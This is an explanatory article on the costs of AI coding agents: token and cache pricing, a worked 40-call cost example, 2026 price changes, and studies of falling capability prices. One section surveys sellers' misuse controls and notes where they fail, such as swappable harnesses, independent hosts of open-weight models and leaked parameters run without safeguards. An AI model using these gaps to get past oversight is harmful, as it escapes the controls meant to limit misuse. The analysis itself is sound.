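# Low-cost AI models for coding and agents: prices, access and safety controls

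## How agents are run and paid for through an API

Low-cost AI models for coding and agents are large language models, which are programs that continue the text they receive. Companies sell them cheaply enough that a small programming job can cost a few cents. OpenAI and Anthropic, two American companies, sell some of the best-known models. Others, such as the Chinese company DeepSeek, publish models that anyone can download. Lower prices let more people build software that acts on its own for many steps, and they raise the question of how far the sellers' measures against misuse can reach. Buyers pay for the amount of text, and one finished job uses much more text than the request and the answer alone.

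Here, "developer" means the company that trains a model, and "builder" means a person or firm that makes software systems with one.

### Tokens, calls and the agent loop

Models read and write tokens, and sellers bill by the token. A token is usually a word or part of a word, represented as a whole number that points to an entry in the model's vocabulary. The number of tokens in a text can vary by model. According to *Claude Fable 5.1 pricing*, a guide by the software vendor eesel AI, the same text comes to roughly 30% more tokens on Anthropic's newer Claude models than on those before Claude Opus 4.7. Two models with the same price per token can therefore cost different amounts for the same page.

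An API (application programming interface) lets a builder's program send requests to a model on someone else's computers. One request with its reply is an API call, and the text in the request is the prompt. The computers running the model first process all the input tokens and then generate the output tokens, as Cloudflare explains in *Prompt caching*. Sellers price input and output separately. For each of the three models in the example below, an output token costs five times as much as an input token.

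A single call to a model produces only text, so builders run the model in a loop to get work done. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding program. The program sends the user's request to the model, which replies with either a final message or a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. If the reply contains a tool call, the program runs the command, adds the result to the end of the prompt and calls the model again. The loop ends when a reply contains no tool call. A model running in such a loop is called an agent. The software around it, which assembles the prompt, supplies the tools and runs the commands, is called the harness.

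An agent's prompt is long even before the user's request is added. Codex includes definitions of the available tools, rules about which files and network connections the agent may use, instructions from the user's project, and a note of the current folder. A reasonable assumption for the length of this material is 10,000 tokens. *Don't Break the Cache* (2026) used standing instructions of that length in its test of more than 500 agent sessions.

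From there the prompt grows at every step. The model keeps nothing between requests, so each time the harness has to send the standing instructions, all earlier messages, every tool result and, at the end, whatever is new. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* describes the same arrangement for Claude Code, the company's coding harness. OpenAI offers an optional setting that lets a harness refer back to an earlier response, but Codex doesn't use it. The main reason Bolin gives is that self-contained requests suit customers who have chosen zero data retention, under which OpenAI does not store their data.

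If each step adds the same amount of text, the total that the model reads over a run grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Prompt caching keeps this affordable. The seller's servers store the results of processing a prompt for a while. When the next request begins with exactly the same tokens, the servers reuse those results and process only the new part. The seller charges a reduced rate for the repeated tokens, which are called cached input.

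The match must be exact from the first token onward. In Codex, switching models or changing the set of tools partway through a conversation breaks the match. An early version of Codex also broke it by listing some tools in an inconsistent order. Caches also expire if unused. Anthropic offers lifetimes of five minutes and one hour, and OpenAI's *The builder's guide to GPT‑5.6* (2026) gives a minimum of 30 minutes for GPT‑5.6 models.

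### What one run costs

According to its help pages, OpenAI calculates a bill by multiplying the number of tokens in each category by that category's rate and adding the results. The task cost is this total for all the calls made in one attempt at a task.

task cost = fresh input × input price + cached input × cached price + output × output price

An agent might make 40 calls, starting with a 10,000-token prompt. If the model outputs 500 tokens per call and the tool results add another 1,500, each prompt is 2,000 tokens longer than the last. The fortieth prompt is then 10,000 + 39 × 2,000 = 88,000 tokens long.

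The forty prompts total 1,960,000 tokens. Of these, 88,000 are fresh, with 10,000 in the first call and 2,000 in each of the next 39. The other 1,872,000 are repeats, which all count as cached input if the cache never fails. Output is 40 × 500 = 20,000 tokens. The builder pays for the model's output at the output rate when it is generated, as fresh input on the next call, and at the cached rate on every call after that.

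The table uses public prices per million tokens for three models. The prices for GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI's small model, and GPT-6.1 Sol, its mid-priced one, are from OpenAI's price list in October 2026. The prices for Claude Fable 5.1, a much more expensive model, are from Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* (2026).

| Model | Price per million tokens (input / cached / output) | Fresh input | Cached input | Output | Task cost | Task cost without caching |
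|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.01 / $0.50 | $0.009 | $0.019 | $0.010 | $0.04 | $0.21 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $2 / $0.10 / $10 | $0.176 | $0.187 | $0.200 | $0.56 | $4.12 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $10 / $0.25 / $50 | $0.880 | $0.468 | $1.000 | $2.35 | $20.60 |

Fable's input and output prices are 100 times Luna's, but its cached rate is only 25 times Luna's, so the run costs about 63 times as much with Fable. Comparing input prices alone would overstate the difference in cost.

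Cached input makes up about 95% of the tokens in this 40-call run but only a third of the cost on Sol and a fifth on Fable. Woolf (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, puts cache reads at 96–99% of "total token expenditure" in agentic coding and concludes that a 75% cut in the cached rate makes a model 70–75% cheaper to use. His conclusion would follow if 96–99% were a share of spending. The figure is believable as a share of tokens, but then the saving is much smaller. Fable's cached rate fell by 75%, from $1.00 to $0.25, between versions 5 and 5.1, which cuts the bill for this run by 37%, from $3.75 to $2.35. Anthropic claimed a saving of up to 45% for the new version.

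Cached input makes up more of the bill in longer runs. Bolin writes that with cache hits, computation grows linearly with the length of the conversation instead of quadratically. This is true of the computation, but the bill grows faster because the seller charges for cached input every time the model rereads it, though on Sol at only a twentieth of the input rate. If the example is extended to 100 calls, 2.5 times as many, the Sol bill becomes 3.5 times as large, at $1.99, and cached input accounts for more than half of it.

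The example is also a best case for caching. Caching saves 86% on Sol here, whereas *Don't Break the Cache* measured savings of 41–80% across several sellers. If the cache expires before the fortieth call, for example because the builder takes a lunch break, the model must process 86,000 old tokens at the full rate, which adds $0.16 to a $0.56 bill.

The table leaves out several charges. Both companies usually charge 25% more than the input price to write text to the cache, and Anthropic charges double the input price for its one-hour cache. If the run writes all its fresh input to the cache, it costs $0.61 on Sol and $2.57 on Fable, or $3.23 on Fable with the one-hour cache. Tools can also have fees, which may exceed the cost of tokens on very cheap models. OpenAI charges $10 per thousand web searches, so four searches cost about as much as all the tokens in the 40-call run on Luna.

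OpenAI also doubles its input and cached rates for very long prompts. For GPT-6 Astra, the threshold is 272,000 input tokens, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page, well above the 88,000 here. Harnesses usually shorten the history before it grows too long, through a step called compaction that replaces the conversation so far with a much shorter version. Another method is to let the model write a small program that filters tool results before they enter the prompt. Rogo, a financial research company quoted in OpenAI's builder's guide, reported 21% fewer input tokens at the same quality, but a customer's remark in a seller's guide is weak evidence for other workloads.

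Newer versions have changed these costs little. *GPT-6.2 Sol API Pricing & Speed* (2026), from the price tracker ModelIndex.ai, lists the same three rates for GPT-6.2 Sol, which was released in November 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8, $40 and $0.20, which would lower the cost of the Fable run to $1.88.

The largest simplification is that all three models make the same 40 calls and use the same number of tokens. Real models differ in both, and in how often they succeed. Cost-of-pass accounts for failure by dividing the task cost by the success rate, which gives the expected cost of one correct result. If Luna finished the job half the time, a correct result would cost about 7.5 cents, assuming that checking the results costs nothing.

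### Ways to get a model, and what the seller controls

Sellers have a fairly small set of safety controls against harmful use. A developer can train a model to refuse certain requests. Whoever runs the model can automatically screen prompts and replies, check customers' identities, keep and monitor records, and ban accounts. A seller can also withhold a model from the general public or withdraw it. Trained refusals are part of the model itself, but the other controls work only while someone other than the user is running it.

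| Route | Who runs the model | What the user pays | Controls available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's API | Developer or a partner cloud company | Price per token | The full list |
| Subscription | Developer | Flat fee, with usage limits | The full list, plus the design of the seller's own harness |
| Host of an open-weight model | Host | Price per token | Trained refusals; the others if the host chooses to apply them |
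| Own machines | User | Hardware and electricity | Trained refusals, unless someone removes them |

The developer's API allows the tightest control, and Anthropic uses most of the listed controls on its strongest public model. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, automatic safeguards flag many queries about cybersecurity and biology and send them to less capable models. In most Claude applications, flagged cybersecurity queries go to Opus 4.8 and biology queries go to Opus 5, while API customers have to configure the fallback themselves. Security teams and life scientists can apply for verification to get adjusted safeguards if the standard ones interfere with their legitimate work. Anthropic also keeps customers' data for 30 days by default for safety monitoring, except for eligible customers with zero data retention.

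These controls can add slightly to the bill. In Claude Code, a fallback counts as a change of model, so the cache is lost. A fallback at the fortieth call of the example would mean the replacement model had to read 88,000 tokens without the cache, which would cost about $0.44 at either Opus model's input price of $5 per million tokens.

Anthropic also sells Claude Mythos 5.1, a less restricted version of Claude Fable 5.1, at the same posted prices. Vonk explains in *Claude Fable 5.1 is out, and the saving lives in the cache* (2026) that the two share one set of trained parameters and differ only in their safeguards. Axios reported in *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) that Mythos goes to vetted partners in areas such as cybersecurity and life sciences. If the parameters are the same, the safeguards that make the two products behave differently must be in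 the system around the model. Customers can't change them there, but anyone who obtained leaked parameters could run the model without them.

The crudest way to control access to a model is to limit its release or withdraw it. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and took it offline three days later under a US government directive, according to Vonk. The company later restored access. OpenAI first gave its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of trusted partners at the US government's request, according to the announcement quoted on Simon Willison's weblog.

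Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offer Claude models, and the list prices on their global services match Anthropic's own. On Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud's agent platform, the cache is stored in the cloud company's infrastructure. The company handling the customer's text is therefore different from the one that trained the model, and monitoring presumably requires some cooperation between them.

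A subscription replaces the price per token with a monthly fee and a limit on use. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6* lists which models each ChatGPT and Codex plan includes, and Anthropic has a similar range of plans. Lower API prices do not automatically let subscribers do more within the limit. Woolf writes that the price cuts of 2026 also apply to subscription harnesses, but paddo (2026), in *Two Meters*, a developer's account of the Fable 5.1 release, writes that the cheaper cached rate applied only where Anthropic bills by the token. Within two days of that release, Max subscribers were complaining that they used up a five-hour allowance in 15 to 20 minutes. On this cut, paddo seems to be right. For safety, a subscription resembles the API, except that the seller usually supplies the harness too and can decide when the agent must stop and ask for permission.

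That last advantage is limited, because harnesses are easy to swap. Codex works with any server that follows the same request format, so a builder can keep the program and point it at another company's model. Woolf describes changing models by using a toggle in the harness or by changing the name in a request to OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many sellers. Checks inside the harness mostly protect the person using it, and they have gaps. For example, the restrictions Codex places on its own command-line tool don't cover tools the user connects from elsewhere. A check meant to restrict a user who wants to avoid it has to run on the seller's side. ByteByteGo's *How ChatGPT Optimizes its Agent Loop*, which draws on interviews with OpenAI engineers, places OpenAI's safety checks there, in the API layer.

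An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Companies that run these models and sell access to them are called hosts, and their prices can be very low. DeepSeek V4 Flash, an open-weight model, appeared in April 2026 at $0.14 for input, $0.28 for output and $0.0028 for cached input. At those prices, the 40-call run costs a little over two cents. A host sees its customers' prompts and can screen them, keep records or close accounts. The original developer has no control over customers who buy from an independent host. Where several hosts sell the same model, a customer banned by one can switch to another unless the others ban them too.

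When users run a model on their own machines, no seller is involved. Nobody else sees the prompts, there is no account to close, and no company or government can switch the model off remotely. Users still need a harness, but they can use Codex CLI for free. OpenAI publishes its source code, and it can connect to any server that follows the required API format, including one on the user's own machine.

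## What price lists show

Sellers publish prices per million tokens, and these lists are the most easily checked evidence of how fast models have become cheaper. Between June and December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic cut most of their posted prices, in one case by more than 90%. During the same months, DeepSeek raised its prices, Google ended a half-price offer, and OpenAI introduced a flagship model at twice the input price of the previous one.

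### From GPT-4 to the spring of 2026

OpenAI charged $30 per million input tokens for GPT-4 in March 2023. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026), an economic study of token prices, lists lower prices for the company's main models since then: $10 for GPT-4 Turbo in November 2023, $5 for GPT-4o in May 2024 and $2 for GPT-4.1 in April 2025. The price fell 93% in 25 months.

OpenAI's prices then started to rise. GPT-5.2 cost $1.75 for input and $14 for output at its release in December 2025, according to the news site TestingCatalog. By May 2026 the company's top model was GPT-5.5, which cost $5 and $30. *The Unsustainable Subsidy* (Tunguz, 2026), an investor's comparison of three sellers, describes OpenAI's flagship as "seemingly subsidized for a while" and puts Google's price increase at threefold a year.

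Google's price lists show a steep rise for its Flash models. Du records Gemini 2.0 Flash, a small and fast model, at $0.10 for input in February 2025. Google Cloud now lists Gemini 3 Flash Preview at $0.50 and Gemini 3.5 Flash at $1.50. The newer Flash models can do much more, so the price of a given ability may have fallen over the same period even though Flash models became more expensive.

Tunguz argues that sellers cut prices when they have plenty of cash and want customers, and raise them when cash is tight. In May he thought all three companies had reached the point of raising prices, but ten weeks later OpenAI cut one of its prices by 80%.

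### The cuts of 2026

That cut was to GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest of three models OpenAI announced on 26 June. On 30 July, OpenAI lowered Luna's price from $1 to $0.20 for input and from $6 to $1.20 for output. It also cut the price of GPT-5.6 Terra, the middle model, by 20%. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* notes that such cuts often come months after a launch, whereas this one came after three weeks.

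OpenAI then cut the price of GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three, on 21 August. Business Standard's *OpenAI cuts developer pricing for GPT-5.6 Sol model by more than 20%* (2026) reported the change. Input and cached input prices fell by 20% and output prices by a third, which reduced the cost of the 40-call run in the previous section by 24%. The cut was temporary, and OpenAI's price list gave 30 November as its end date.

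A month later, on 22 September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol at half the promotional price and GPT-6 Luna at half the earlier Luna's input price. Franzen (2026) reports in *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* that a spokesperson confirmed these prices were permanent. Woolf calls GPT-6 Sol "a dud performancewise". OpenAI replaced it after a week with GPT-6.1 Sol and halved the cached rate.

Anthropic moved at almost the same pace. Claude Sonnet 5, its mid-priced model, launched on 30 June at an introductory price of $2 and $10, which the company made permanent in August. Claude Opus 5.5, released on the same day as GPT-6 Sol, cost 20% less than Opus 5 for input and output and 60% less for cached input. Claude Fable 5 launched in June at $10 and $50, which Anthropic noted at the time was less than half the price of the restricted Claude Mythos Preview. Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November at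 $8 and $40.

Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic debuts updated Claude Fable and Mythos models*, found the new Fable 20% cheaper than OpenAI's flagship, GPT-6 Astra, for input and output, and 80% cheaper for cached input. The gap in input and output prices lasted eight days, until OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November at $8 for input and $40 for output (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). *GPT-6.2 Astra API Pricing & Speed* (2026), from the price tracker ModelIndex.ai, lists the model's cached input price as $0.40, still double Anthropic's.

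The table gives prices per million tokens and the cost of the 40-call run at each set of prices, assuming the cache never fails. The last row for each family shows prices in early December.

| Model | Date in 2026 | Input | Cached input | Output | 40-call run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 26 June | $1.00 | $0.10 | $6.00 | $0.40 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, after the cut | 30 July | $0.20 | $0.02 | $1.20 | $0.08 |
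| GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.50 | $0.04 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26 June | $5.00 | $0.50 | $30.00 | $1.98 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, promotional | 21 August | $4.00 | $0.40 | $20.00 | $1.50 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 22 September | $2.00 | $0.20 | $10.00 | $0.75 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 29 September | $2.00 | $0.10 | $10.00 | $0.56 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 17 November | $2.00 | $0.10 | $10.00 | $0.56 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | $10.00 | $1.00 | $50.00 | $3.75 |
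| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November | $8.00 | $0.40 | $40.00 | $2.25 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | $5.00 | $0.50 | $25.00 | $1.88 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September | $4.00 | $0.20 | $20.00 | $1.13 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | $10.00 | $1.00 | $50.00 | $3.75 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 September | $10.00 | $0.25 | $50.00 | $2.35 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | $8.00 | $0.20 | $40.00 | $1.88 |
| Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon, promotional | to 30 November | $2.00 | $0.10 | $10.00 | $0.56 |
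| Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon | 1 December | $4.00 | $0.20 | $20.00 | $1.13 |

The cost of the run on Luna fell from 40 cents to less than 4 cents in under three months. On Sol, it fell by 71% between June and the end of September, close to Woolf's estimate of 75%. Woolf puts the saving from moving from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 at 40–60%, and the saving on this run is 40%.

Except for the two cuts in July and August, builders had to switch models to get a lower price. OpenAI's rate card for business use of ChatGPT still lists GPT-5.3 output at $14, 40% more than GPT-6.2 Sol, and GPT-6 Sol at its old cached rate of $0.20. A firm that has tested its software with one model and doesn't want to repeat the work doesn't benefit from a lower price on that model's successor.

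### Prices that rose

In April, DeepSeek V4 Flash set the low end of the market at $0.14 for input and $0.28 for output. On 1 July, The Next Web's *DeepSeek breaks China’s AI price war with peak-hour surge pricing* (2026) reported that the company planned to double its V4 prices during two busy periods each day. The increase it announced in August was much larger. From 16 August, according to Fortune (2026), V4 Flash output cost $1.32 at peak hours (4.7 times the old price) and $0.66 at other times (2.4 times the old price).

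The next version, V4.1 Flash, was slightly cheaper. Franzen's comparison of sellers on 22 September lists it at $0.30 for input and $1.20 for output at peak hours, and $0.15 and $0.60 off-peak. GPT-6 Luna's input and output prices were lower than both the peak and off-peak rates from the day it came out. At DeepSeek's peak rates, the 40-call run cost 5 cents for fresh input and output, before any charge for cached input, so the whole run was cheaper on Luna.

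Franzen's table shows other companies selling models at or below DeepSeek's old price. The Chinese company Xiaomi matches it, charging $0.14 and $0.28 for MiMo-V2.6-Flash, and Meta charges $0.10 and $0.20 for a version of its Muse Spark model.

Google's prices rose on 1 December because a promotion ended that had given customers half their spending on Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon back as credits. The promotional prices of these models matched GPT-6.1 Sol's in all three categories, and the full prices match those of Claude Opus 5.5. Both models charge $4 for input, twice the price of Gemini 3.1 Pro in Tunguz's table. Google Cloud has two cheaper models in the same generation, Gemini 4 Neon ($3 and $15) and Gemini 4 Hydrogen ($1.50 and $7.50). Its recent Flash models are half price until 1 January 2027.

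### Cheap, middle and top tiers

Du's study offers a way to reconcile the rises with the falls. It divides models into an economy tier below $0.50 per million input tokens, a middle tier from $0.50 to $5, and a flagship tier above $5. Du collected 62 prices from 2020 to early 2026 by hand, covering seven developers, and fitted a curve of steady percentage decline to each tier:

P(t) = P₀ × e^(−λt)

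Here P₀ is the starting price, t is the time in years and λ is the rate of decline. The price halves every ln 2 / λ years. Du finds that prices halve every 1.10 years in the economy tier, every 1.55 years in the middle tier and every 3.59 years for flagships.

The curves fit poorly. The date accounts for about a fifth of the variation in prices for economy models, under a third for the middle tier and 3% for flagships. Du concludes that flagship prices follow no exponential trend, and attributes this to the high prices of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The average premium for reasoning in Du's data is 31.5 times, but this figure is unreliable because it comes from only four quarters, in which the premium ranged from 0.5 to 83 times.

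Sorting models by price also partly determines the result. If a flagship's price falls below $5, the model leaves the flagship tier, so the tier's prices don't reflect the full drop. Du doesn't apply the price limits consistently, either. Du's definitions list GPT-4 as an example of a flagship, but Du uses its price history to illustrate the middle tier. The fitted curve for that tier starts at about $61, twelve times the tier's upper limit.

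Price changes since June, after Du's data end, show the same order without any sorting by price. From June to December, input prices fell by 90% for Luna, 60% for Sol and 20% for Fable.

However, this pattern depends on tracking prices by product name. Sol was OpenAI's best GPT-5.6 model in June, but by September it was the middle model, below Astra. Excluding the Pro versions, which cost far more, the input price of OpenAI's flagship model rose from $1.75 in December 2025 to $5 in June and $10 in September, then fell to $8 in November. A builder who always wants OpenAI's best model now pays more than four times as much per input token as a year ago, while one who can manage with a small model pays a fraction of June's price.

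### Why the cached rate matters to agents

Most of the text an agent sends is cached input, but press coverage of prices often omits the cached rate. Franzen's September table ranks models by the sum of their input and output prices. This weights the two equally, although the 40-call run reads 98 tokens for every token it writes. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol both total $12, but the run costs 25% less on GPT-6.1 Sol because of its lower cached rate.

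The discount for cached input grew during the year. In June and July, OpenAI and Anthropic charged 10% of the input price for cached input on GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna, Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and Fable 5. Cached input now costs 5% of the input price on GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Opus 5.5 and the Gemini 4 models, and 2.5% on Fable 5.2. It still costs 10% on GPT-6 Luna. DeepSeek had already cut its rate to 2% in April. When Fable 5.2 was 20% cheaper than GPT-6 Astra on input and output, its much lower cached rate made the 40-call run 50% cheaper.

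It is still easy to overrate a cut in the cached rate. Woolf's estimate that a 75% cut saves 70–75% was about twice the 37% that the 40-call run saves in the step from Fable 5 to 5.1. The saving depends on how much of the bill is for cached input:

saving = 75% × (cost of cached input / total cost before the cut)

Saving 70% requires cached input to account for at least 93% of the bill. At Fable 5's prices, cached input makes up only half the bill for this run, because a fresh input token costs ten times as much as a cached one and an output token costs fifty times as much.

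Other assumptions raise the figure, but not to 70%. If Woolf's range of 96–99% is read as a share of tokens, and fresh input and output keep the proportions of the example, the saving is 43–64%. The saving also grows with longer runs, reaching 53% if the example continues to 100 calls. It would reach 70% only after about 625 calls, when a single prompt would be 1.26 million tokens long, above OpenAI's stated limit of 1.05 million for GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's figure of up to 45% corresponds to a run of about 63 calls.

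Cache misses reduce the saving. Woolf says that 90–100% of requests for cached text succeed. If 10% of the repeated tokens in the 40-call run miss the cache, switching from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 lowers the bill by 23%. Staying on Fable 5 and eliminating those misses would lower it by 31%.

### What the lists leave out

Large customers may pay less than the posted price. Google offers volume discounts to enterprises, and Google Cloud offers discounts to customers who commit to a level of spending. Individual contract terms are mostly private, so posted prices are better evidence of what a small developer pays than of what a bank or large software company pays.

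Even a model's public price depends on the type of service. OpenAI lists four input prices for GPT-6 Astra, from $5 to $60 per million tokens, and adds 10% for processing in a chosen region. Customers who can wait often get a discount. Google takes 50% off for work submitted in batches. Kimi's *Model Pricing* lists a batch rate of 60% of the standard price for Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. It also lists a separate charge for writing text to the cache.

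A more serious omission from price lists is the number of tokens a model needs for a task. GPT-6 Astra launched at the same three prices as Claude Fable 5, but the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, which Willison quotes, found that Astra cost less than half as much per coding task for the same score. Astra also cost about the same per task as GPT-5.6 Sol, although Astra's posted prices were 2.5 times as high at the time.

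A similar effect accounts for part of the improvement in GPT-6.2 Astra. According to Rojas, OpenAI reports that the model beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, at less than a third of the cost. Input and output prices had fallen by 20% and the cached rate by 60%, so lower prices alone could not have reduced the cost by more than 60%. The model must also have used fewer tokens, which fits OpenAI's statement in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that both new models give better results with less output.

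A model with lower list prices can cost more to use. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reports results from Anthropic's own tests on FrontierCode 2.0, which checks whether a model's changes to real software are good enough to accept. Opus 5.5's input and output prices are half of Fable 5.2's, but Opus cost $12.82 per task, while Fable cost $6.72 for nearly the same score. The effort setting, which controls how much a model works on a problem before it answers, was at its maximum for Opus but not for Fable. At maximum effort, Fable cost $44.70 per task and scored lower than it did one setting below.

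Price lists also don't show quality, which can change while the price stays the same. DeepSeek updated V4 Flash on 31 July, and its score on Artificial Analysis's index of economically useful tasks rose from 40 to 50, according to *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. It then cost $0.03 per task, compared with $0.05 for GPT-5.6 Luna, which scored 51. DeepSeek raised its prices two weeks later. If its other rates rose as much as the output price, the same task then cost about $0.14 at peak hours and $0.07 off-peak, which made Luna cheaper even though Luna's price hadn't changed.

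## Estimates of the price of a fixed level of capability

Price lists give the prices of individual products, but a developer who needs a certain level of capability can switch to whichever product provides it at the lowest price. Recent estimates of how fast the price of a fixed level of capability falls range from 1.7-fold to 13-fold a year, with far higher figures for some single tests. The estimates differ mainly because researchers count different things as the price and include different models. There is much less evidence on software work than on science and mathematics questions.

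### The cheapest model that reaches a score

The simplest method is to pick a test and a score, then track the price of the cheapest model on sale that reaches it. *Welcome to LLMflation* (Appenzeller, 2024), an article for the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, does this with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. In November 2021 only GPT-3 could score 42, at $60 per million tokens. Three years later Llama 3.2 3B, a small open-weight model, reached the same score for $0.06, a 1,000-fold fall in price, or tenfold a year. At a score of 83, the price fell 62-fold between March 2023 and November 2024, or about twelvefold a year.

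In 2025 Epoch AI, a research organization that collects data on AI progress, applied the method to six tests and found that prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the score. The table gives an example from its data. It lists the models that successively lowered the price of scoring 33% on GPQA Diamond, a PhD-level multiple-choice exam in physics, chemistry and biology. GPT-4 got that score in March 2023.

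| Date | Model | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | $37.50 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | $15.00 |
| February 2024 | Mistral Large | $6.00 |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | $0.50 |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | $0.13 |
| December 2024 | Phi 4 | $0.12 |

Epoch AI fitted a steady percentage decline to these prices. The fitted price falls from $53 to $0.08 in 21 months, which gives the 40-fold yearly drop Epoch AI reports for this score. The first and last actual prices give a 27-fold yearly drop. Most of the decline came in less than three months, between February and May 2024, so neither rate describes a typical month. The score is also low, since guessing among four options would get 25%.

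Annualizing a price decline measured over only a few months can produce a very large yearly rate. On the same exam, matching GPT-4o cost $7.50 in May 2024 and $0.12 that December. This 62-fold fall in seven months is equivalent to a fall of more than 1,000-fold per year. Epoch AI cautioned that the fastest declines were all recent and might not last.

Models with the same score don't always have the same ability. HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, is the only coding test among the six. GPT-4 scored 67 on it at release. Three months later GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 71, although it was clearly the weaker model on MMLU (68 against 86). The series therefore shows an elevenfold fall in the price of "GPT-4-level" programming, but few programmers would have said that GPT-3.5 Turbo matched GPT-4. Developers can also train models on test questions, deliberately or not, which Appenzeller names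 as a weakness of his own estimate.

Both studies use the price per token, so they miss any change in the number of tokens a model needs to reach an answer.

### The cost of a whole test

Later studies count the tokens a model uses and calculate the cost of running the whole test. *Cost-of-pass* (Erol and colleagues, 2025) tracks the expected cost of one correct answer. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) reports that this cost fell 24.5-fold a year on MATH 500, a collection of mathematics problems, and 3.23-fold a year on AIME 2024, a high-school competition paper. Both tests cover mathematics and the method is the same, so the choice of test alone can change the estimated rate of decline almost eightfold.

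Gundlach and colleagues built a larger dataset. They took token prices from archived pages of Artificial Analysis, covering April 2024 to November 2025, and always used the cheapest seller. They multiplied these prices by the number of tokens each model had used in Epoch AI's test runs. For each test they then estimated this regression:

log(cost of the test) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × time

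The logit of a score is ln(score / (1 − score)). It stretches the scale near the top, so a rise from 90% to 95% counts for more than a rise from 50% to 55%. β₂ is the yearly change in the log of the cost among models with equal scores, so the cost falls by a factor of e^(−β₂) a year.

The main sample excludes every model that scored lower and cost more than an earlier one. The remaining models were the best value when they were released, so a buyer who cared only about the test would choose among them.

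| Test | Yearly fall, best-value models | 90% interval | Yearly fall, all models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 | 3.8-fold |
| AIME practice papers | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 | 7.0-fold |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32.2 | 1.6-fold |

Gundlach and colleagues summarize this as a 5- to 10-fold fall each year. The data support that for science and mathematics but not for software. The estimate is weakest on SWE-bench Verified, the test closest to what a coding agent does, which asks a model to fix real problems in open-source programs. That test has only 21 price points from 19 models, and the best-value sample has 13. The interval for the yearly change in cost runs from a rise of almost half to a 32-fold fall, and Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that it includes the possibility of no progress. Cached input is a large part of the cost of this test,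 but they had no historical cache prices and used current ones throughout.

The rate of decline also depends on the score the buyer needs. When Gundlach and colleagues sorted models into bands by GPQA Diamond score, the cost fell 31-fold a year in the top band and 1.7-fold in the bottom band. A plausible reason is that the weakest models were already cheap. A model that has just reached a new score tends to be large and expensive, and smaller models soon match it.

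Gundlach and colleagues also estimate how much each cause contributed to the decline. Anyone can host an open-weight model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it, and a fall in that price should mostly reflect better technology. On GPQA Diamond, the cost of best-value open-weight models fell 4.6-fold a year. Hardware costs fall by about 30% a year, a factor of 1.4. Dividing 4.6 by 1.4 leaves about 3.2 for what they call algorithmic progress, which includes better training data and training small models to imitate large ones. The cost of all best-value models fell 5.3-fold a year, which is 1.15 times the open-weight rate, and they attribute the difference to shrinking profit margins.

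The same calculation for the AIME papers gives 3.3 for algorithms and 2.5 for margins. The algorithm figure is about 3 on both tests, but the effect of competition varies between them. However, the algorithm figure is a remainder, so it includes any error in the other two factors. It also applies only to best-value models. Across all open-weight models on GPQA Diamond, the remainder is 0.85, which would mean that they became slightly less efficient. Du splits the decline in token prices similarly but attributes none of it to hardware, so the size of the hardware share is also unsettled.

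Epoch AI published new estimates in September 2026. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, finds that the cost of a given level of performance has fallen 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. The study identifies the cheapest combination of model, reasoning setting and token limit for each score. Its five tests cover mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess, but not software work. According to Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, the cost of AI is falling four times as fast as that of DNA sequencing and six times as fast as that of computing.

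The price fall in the report's best-known example was much faster than the report's average. In January 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, OpenAI's o3 needed about $0.30 per question to score 75% on GPQA Diamond. GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score in mid-2026 for $0.0004 per question. *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) puts the fall at roughly 725-fold in under 18 months. That is at least 80-fold a year, six times the report's average rate. Lower token prices explain only part of the fall. Even excluding the cost of input tokens, $0.0004 buys only 67 output tokens at Luna's launch price and 333 after the July price cut. Luna must therefore have answered with very little written reasoning, while o3 worked through each problem at length.

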